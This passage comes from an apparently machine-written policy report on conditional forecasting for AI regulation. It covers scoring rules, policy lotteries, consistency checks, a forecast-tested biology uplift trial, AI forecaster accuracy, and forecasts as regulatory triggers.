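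Othman and Sandholm had shown in 2010 that no scoring rule can prevent this in a market whose sponsor always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any rule that ever leaves an option with no chance of being chosen. The reasoning is fairly simple:

1. The sponsor can check a forecast only for the option she chooses.
2. Suppose she will certainly not choose audits, and two experts disagree only about audits. Any given set of answers then has the same expected payment for both experts.
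3. If one set of answers is the most profitable for the first expert, it is also the most profitable for the second. But honesty requires them to give different answers, so no payment rule can make honesty the single best policy for both.

If every option has some chance of being chosen, the sponsor can divide each payment by the chance of the option she chose. She then pays 20 times as much when an option with a 5% chance comes up, so on average every option counts equally and the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. But this can make the payments very large. If the basic reward is up to $1,000, an option with a 0.1% chance could cost the sponsor $1 million. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero.

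The guarantee assumes that experts care only about their average payment, consider each forecast separately, and have no stake in the decision. An AI company betting on its own regulation would violate the last assumption. The impossibility result does not apply when the decision-maker consults a single expert and needs only the name of the best option. Othman and Sandholm found that she can then get an honest answer without randomising.

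*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes another way to avoid choosing options that look worse. Experts forecast a related quantity, and the decision-maker applies a fixed rule to their answers. An agency might ask how many dangerous flaws an independent test will find in a new model, and require a long review if the forecast exceeds five. The test takes place either way, so the agency can score every forecast. But the experts no longer estimate what the review would achieve, and the agency itself has to work out whether five is the right threshold.

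### What a government could realistically do

Legislatures are unlikely to decide at random whether to regulate frontier AI. Even a 0.1% chance of a random decision would be hard to defend to people who think the law prevents a catastrophe, and a forecasting platform can't commit Congress to making one. For a single national law, forecasters can realistically use the hypothetical wording, separate questions for each state of the world, and sometimes a decision settled almost by chance.

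People making smaller decisions are freer to decide by lot. Suppose a foundation has twenty proposals for state campaigns for AI audits and money for ten. It could choose the ten by lottery and ask forecasters how likely each state is to pass an audit law if its campaign is chosen and if it isn't. The difference between the two probabilities is the change in P(A) used in the leverage formula, though it doesn't show what effect the audits would have.

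A government can also randomise the order in which a law takes effect. Congress could vary a delay like the SAFE AI Act's 18 months so that some companies start earlier than others:

> A federal law requires security audits at 40 AI companies. A public lottery decides which 20 start in January 2028 and which 20 start in January 2029. How likely is a company in the early group to have a model stolen during 2028? How likely is a company in the late group?

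The lottery is easier to defend because every company ends up under the same rules. Comparing early and late companies could still misstate the audits' effect. It would overstate the effect if thieves who find the early companies well protected turn to the late ones, and understate it if late companies improve their security ahead of time.

State-by-state adoption provides more cases, but states don't adopt laws at random. Cautious states will tend to legislate first, so comparing early and late states has the same confounding as a national forecast. Restricting the question to states where the bill passed or failed by a vote or two would help, and such votes are less rare across fifty legislatures than in Congress. But if companies release the same model everywhere, a California law that makes it safer also protects people in Nevada, so comparing the two states will understate the law's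 effect. Regional comparisons suit rules about local uses of AI, such as in hospitals or police forces, much better than rules about frontier models.

These designs can improve one step of a longer calculation, though none of them measures the effect on a $100 billion disaster. If forecasters expected the early audits to halve thefts, an analyst could use that relative risk for the theft step in a model of how stolen systems lead to large attacks. She would still have to rely on hypothetical questions for the later steps, including how attackers adapt once every company has been audited.

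## Checking the forecasts and deciding what weight they bear

Lotteries can settle only a few steps in the argument about an AI policy. For the other steps, a policymaker has to decide how much to trust forecasters' estimates, usually years before anyone knows the outcome.

### Why scores come late or never

Forecasting platforms measure accuracy with a scoring rule. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

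A platform voids one forecast in every conditional pair, so it cannot score the difference between the two, which is what policymakers most want to know. Good scores on the "if not" forecasts are also weak evidence about the accuracy of the "if" forecasts, since a world that changes little is easier to forecast.

If T is rare, even the scored half provides little evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of an epidemic under some policy at 0.4%, another puts it at 1.25%, and one of them is right. On average, the results would favour the right one by 20 to 1 only after roughly 500 to 750 independent cases. If governments adopted such policies 7% of the time, collecting that many cases would require 7,000 to 11,000 conditional questions.

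*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that nobody can calibrate forecasters on AGI directly, so analysts have to track forecasters' accuracy on intermediate questions that resolve sooner. The same applies to most versions of T. For a policy forecast, these questions could be whether a bill passes, whether the agency hires inspectors, and whether companies comply.

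### Checks that need no outcome

An analyst can check straight away whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a policy a 20% chance of being adopted, and gives T a 4% chance with the policy and a 10% chance without it. Her overall forecast for T should be 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10%, or 8.8%. If she says 5%, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

The inconsistency would cost her money if she were willing to bet at her own odds. Someone could make these trades with her:

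- Buy from her, for 5 cents, a contract that pays $1 if T happens.
- Sell her two contracts that also pay $1 if T happens, one for 4 cents with a refund if the policy fails, and one for 10 cents with a refund if it passes.
- Buy from her, for 1.2 cents, a contract that pays 6 cents if the policy passes.

If the policy passes, the other person loses a total of 1 cent on the first two trades and gains 4.8 cents on the third. If it fails, the other person gains 5 cents on the first two and loses 1.2 cents on the third. Either way, the other person gains 3.8 cents at her expense, which matches the gap between 8.8% and 5%. This set of bets is called a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books to look for contradictions in language models' forecasts.

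No forecaster's probabilities are perfectly consistent, so the analyst has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. A forecaster fails a check if that profit is at least as large as the profit from forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite, which add up to 110%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from a total of 100%, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large.

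The check is weakest for unlikely policies, where a policy analyst most needs it, because the forecast for the world with the policy hardly affects the total. Participants in the AI Pathways workshop gave API restrictions a 7% chance, and recursive self-improvement a 67% chance if they were imposed. Had they said 47% instead of 67%, the implied overall forecast would have fallen by only 1.4 percentage points. It helps to ask forecasters directly for the probability that the policy passes and T happens, then compare the answer with the product of P(A) and P(T | A). Asking the questions on different days also helps, since a forecaster who sees them together can adjust one number to fit the rest.

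Forecasts can pass the check without being accurate or causal. Claude Opus 5 forecast 62% with a pause in AI training, 8% without one, and a 1.5% chance of a pause. These forecasts would pass with an overall forecast of 8.8%, but they are almost no evidence of what a pause would do. Forecasters who answer the causal question may fail the check because, as explained earlier, causal answers need not average to P(T).

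A related check is whether the changes a forecaster expects in her own forecast average to zero. If she expects to be more worried next month, she should be more worried now. For example, if her forecast is 5% and she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an official inquiry will raise it to 9%, she has to expect it to fall to about 3.7% otherwise. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls this the martingale property and cites earlier work in which language models violated it. One large revision isn't evidence of a violation, since surprises happen. But if her revisions across many unrelated questions mostly go the same way, she is probably reacting too slowly to what she already knows.

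### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for how well they predict other forecasters' answers, so the organiser does not have to wait for an outcome. This is attractive for policy questions because other forecasters' answers are available for both halves of a conditional pair, and for a hypothetical question about an imposed policy. The organiser can therefore score all of them within days.

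In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers validated the method in some real settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, where it did as well as ordinary scoring. The method's defenders assume that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict one another than to seek the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions for existential risk from AI, because extra effort may uncover little evidence and forecasters can predict one another by starting from the published medians of an earlier study.

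Reciprocal scoring can therefore expose carelessness and odd misreadings, but not an error that most of the group shares. It may also hide useful knowledge. A virologist who has good reason to put a risk at 2%, but expects everyone else to say 0.3%, scores better by saying 0.3%.

### A trial with forecasts recorded in advance

The best available test of conditional forecasts about AI risk comes from a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading AI models. The main measure was the share of people who completed all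 three core tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were available. The ratios below are calculated from the medians.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
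| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of so few successes would have been about one in a million, so the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. The trial provides weaker evidence about how much AI helps. Its 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 that the forecasts imply. Hong and colleagues estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, because so few people in either group finished.

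The result also shows the limits of reciprocal scoring. Someone who exactly predicted the group's median of 27% would have earned a perfect score, even though 27% was five times too high.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters revised their estimates down, but by its own counts only 40% did.

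### Whether people updated as they had announced

The exercise was partly meant to record beforehand how each possible result would change the forecasters' risk estimates. The institute published medians and counts instead of comparing each person's announced and actual revisions, so its results can't show whether individuals changed their estimates as they had said they would.

The medians allow a rough comparison. When forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Since these estimates rose with the success rate, a real result far below expectations should have lowered the forecast, as it did. The median after the real result of about 5% was 0.2%, fairly close to the 0.3% for the imagined one. But the imagined trial used later models, and rounding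 alone could account for much of the difference. A footnote also appears to give the original median for all 77 people as 0.2%, while the main text gives 0.3%.

The announced figures don't fit the starting forecast as well. Even for the most reassuring of the three imagined results, the median forecast was 0.3%, the same as before anyone knew the outcome. A consistent forecaster who thought results of 5% and 25% equally likely would have started at 0.5%. These are medians from people who may have disagreed, but they suggest that imagining a success made the forecasters more worried than their overall estimates implied.

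The individual revisions don't seem to follow the size of the surprise either. Six of the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately lowered their risk estimate, as did 20 of the other 50, which is 40% of each group. If surprise had driven the revisions, the second group would probably have lowered their estimates more often. But the groups are small, and even the accurate forecasters had mostly expected AI to help more than it did. By then, the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts and three months of other news.

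In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team calls the recorded predictions a very useful reference point but warns that such trials may understate what AI can do, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image. A forecaster who left her estimate unchanged because she thought the trial understated AI's abilities was not necessarily ignoring the evidence.

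For policy forecasts, the size of the error matters as much as how forecasters update. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found across 100 projects that forecasters overestimate the effects of experimental treatments on average, although their average forecast predicts the actual effect well. More confident forecasters were less accurate. If the same is true of AI policies, an analyst should trust a panel's ranking of policies more than its estimate of how far each one would reduce risk.

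### What happened when a condition came true

A second comparison is possible because OpenAI's o3 model met one of the conditions in the 2025 biosecurity study, matching a top team of virologists. The experts' median forecast under that condition was 1.5%, yet the later survey still began at 0.3%. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Biosecurity study | Survey for the trial |
|---|---|---|
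| Respondents behind the median | 46 experts | 77 people, of whom 30 were superforecasters |
| Outcome in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Timing | Before the o3 result | After the o3 result |
| Median without an assumption | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The comparison is more striking because the later survey defined the outcome more broadly, which should have produced a higher figure. The mix of respondents doesn't obviously explain the result either, because the generalist forecasters in the first study gave answers similar to the experts', and even the 75th percentile in the later survey was only 1%. Still, the two groups were different, so the comparison can't show that anyone changed their mind.

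Several explanations remain. Some respondents may not have known about the o3 result, or may have trusted company safeguards that the earlier experts hadn't assumed. The earlier experts may have imagined that a model able to pass the test could do much else. Or the question may have exaggerated their concern by focusing them on a single frightening development, which would fit the answers about imagined trials.

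Whichever is right, an analyst should ask forecasters again once a condition comes true, preferably the same people as before. The same applies to a forecast of T under a law, since forecasters may view the law differently once they see the version Congress passes.

### How AI forecasters perform

AI systems could make many of these checks easier. A language model can answer thousands of conditional questions, and an analyst can ask each one in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust its answers to fit its earlier ones.

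AI forecasts are becoming more accurate. In June 2026 Abaluck compared models on ForecastBench, a running test of forecasts about real events, and found the best about level with the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, so he had to link the two periods through models that appeared in both. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Some of them thought this would prove little, because many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, and with enough attempts one system will eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection about the types of question is relevant to this report.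 A question about how Congress would react to an unprecedented accident is much less like a weather forecast than most of the benchmark's questions are.

Philip Tetlock, who identified the first superforecasters, said at a conference in June that AI may soon be very close to the best human forecasters or better than them (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

AI forecasting systems still give inconsistent forecasts. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested a system built on GPT-5.1, a model then about a year old. They asked it about an event and its opposite, about sets of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, and about events that imply one another. For opposites, the average squared error was 0.047, which means the two probabilities typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. The researchers then trained a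 second, smaller model to reconcile the forecasts, using the reasoning behind them. This reduced the three kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%.

The gain in accuracy depended on the reasoning. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers removed all the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Giving the trained model the forecasts without the reasoning improved the score by 2.7%. This suggests that if a forecaster on a human panel gives four inconsistent numbers, the analyst should ask her to reconsider her reasons before correcting the arithmetic.

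Unlike Yuan and colleagues, Paleka and colleagues tested conditional pairs, using models from 2024. Across the forecasters they compared, the correlation between consistency on conditional questions and accuracy was above 0.9. But when they built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies, it improved on the checks they had designed it to pass without becoming more accurate. A model that has learned to pass a consistency check is therefore not necessarily a better forecaster.

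In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues found that language models generally break Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, when they answer without reasoning. When the models could reason and run code, they came much closer to following the rule, and could even approximate answers that have no exact formula. In one of the two test settings, the researchers specified how likely each result was under each hypothesis. A policy analyst has to judge for herself how much more likely a given accident would be in a dangerous world than in a safe one, and applying Bayes' rule correctly won't fix a mistake in that judgement.

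Testing AI on past events is also risky, because the model may have already seen the answer. *Programming Prescience* (2026) cites this leakage and the difficulty of extrapolating to real forecasting as reasons users distrust such tests. Yuan and colleagues largely avoided leakage by using questions published after the models' training data ended and filtering out later news.

### Whether policy should rely on such numbers

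Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that forecasts of existential risk from AI have no sound basis. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can combine physical laws with thousands of small impacts to estimate the risk from a large asteroid. Neither approach works for human extinction by AI, so the forecaster must rely on judgement. In a large tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster said 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such guesses. They add that people who already worry about AI are more likely to enter the field, which may inflate the estimates.

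They also argue that a good record can't justify a forecast of a rare event. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts except that she never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, reliably telling which is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

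Those numbers overstate the difficulty. If both people answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%. About 100,000 questions would then be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question concerned an event that rare. An AI system could answer a thousand questions in a day. But they would have to be about other kinds of rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, and skill at predicting those may not carry over to forecasts about AI.

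The available records also show errors in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and finds that forecasters, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In the laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people. Forecasters who underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate the effects of those capabilities could reach a reasonable risk estimate by luck, but they would still be wrong about which policies would reduce the risk.

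Much of the objection doesn't apply to forecasts of how policy responds to events, P(A | D). Past laws and disasters provide a reference class, though a loose one, and forecasts about legislation resolve within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Their objection is strongest against a forecast of extinction under some policy, because the outcome is unprecedented and the policy's effect must also be guessed.

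A government that refuses to use numbers still has to judge the risk, however. If it rejects a rule because the risk is speculative, it has decided that the risk is too small to justify the rule. One reader of the essay pointed out that the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk.

It often helps to ask whether a policy would be worthwhile across the whole range of forecasts. In the survey for the trial, the middle half of respondents put the annual risk of a major outbreak between 0.005% and 1%. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of an outbreak that costs $1 trillion. It would be worth $25 million a year at the bottom of the range, $1.5 billion at the median of 0.3%, and $5 billion at the top. The measure would be worth adopting on all of these estimates if it cost $10 million a year, and on none of them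 if it cost $10 billion. The differences between these estimates affect the decision only if the measure costs between $25 million and $5 billion a year.

This comes close to Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to choose policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. But without the forecasts, nobody could tell which policies depend on the disputed numbers. The objection still applies to a severe restriction, such as a ban on open AI models, because the estimated benefit would depend almost entirely on whose guess the government believed.

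### Forecasts as regulatory triggers

Abaluck would give forecasts a more direct role. He proposes that a government or independent agency run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months, assuming the laboratory carries out its current plans. A high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast probability of disaster if development resumed had fallen for a fixed period.

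The argument for acting on a forecast is that waiting for a dangerous capability to appear may mean waiting too long. The forecasters would also know much more than any outside panel. Abaluck requires them to first show their accuracy against human forecasters on events frequent enough to test them, such as model release dates and benchmark results. Until they match superforecasters, he would use human forecasts alongside theirs.

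He concedes that forecasts of counterfactuals would be more relevant to decisions, since a regulator wants to know how the risk would change under each possible rule, but he thinks such forecasts would depend heavily on the rule's details. The forecasts he proposes can therefore indicate that some action is needed, but "they do not reveal the right action". His proposal names a pause as the most natural response, but these forecasts do not show whether a pause would help. Ending the pause requires a further conditional forecast, which may be low because the danger has passed or because the forecasters expect the regulator to watch the laboratory more closely.

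A trigger also depends on the level of risk, which is the least reliable part of a forecast. Abaluck says that an extinction risk above 10% within a year would call for immediate action. GPT-5.1's forecasts for opposite events should sum to 100%, but they were typically off by 22 points, and by about 7 points even after reconciliation. Errors on very unlikely events may be smaller, but a regulator would need to know that before stopping a company's work because of a model's forecast. A sharp rise in the forecasts of an unchanged set of models would be a safer signal, since a constant bias would affect the forecasts equally before and after the rise.

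If the agency pauses development whenever the forecast is high, nobody will learn whether those forecasts were right. The agency could still test the forecasters on less serious events that don't trigger a pause.

For these reasons, a high forecast is better used to start an urgent investigation than to impose a pause automatically. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke at the same conference as Tetlock, wants predictions to take her "up to the point of decision" and a human to be responsible from there. Investigators could also examine which response would reduce the risk most, which the trigger doesn't address.

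### What a report should state

A reader can't judge a conditional forecast from two percentages. At a minimum, the report should give:

- the exact wording and dates of the condition and the outcome, and what the "if not" half includes;
- whether forecasters were to treat the policy's adoption as evidence about the world or to suppose that someone had imposed it;
- the probability of the condition and the overall probability of the outcome, along with both conditional forecasts, so that readers can check whether they fit;
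- the date, the number of people invited and the number who answered each question, with any stake they have in the policy, or the exact version of an AI model and the information it could see;
- the median and spread of each person's estimated effect, calculated before averaging;
- which parts anyone will be able to score, and when;
- what evidence would change the forecast, in which direction and by roughly how much.

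An invented report on the law that would let a US agency block the release of dangerous AI models might read:

In January 2027 we invited 160 specialists, and 40 answered every question. They gave the law a 15% chance of being in force at the end of 2028. Their median forecast of an AI disaster costing at least $100 billion between 2029 and 2033 was 12% if the law is in force and 9% if no such law is. These figures imply an overall risk of 9.5%, and the median overall forecast was 10%. The higher figure with the law mostly reflects the alarm that would lead Congress to pass it. When we asked respondents to suppose that the law had passed or failed for unrelated reasons, their median estimate was that it would lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, and the middle half of answers ranged from no change to a reduction of 4 points. Nobody can score that estimate, but we will score the forecast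 of the law in January 2029 and whichever of the two disaster forecasts applies in January 2034. Most respondents said they would halve their estimate of the law's effect if the agency had no technical staff a year after the law came into force.
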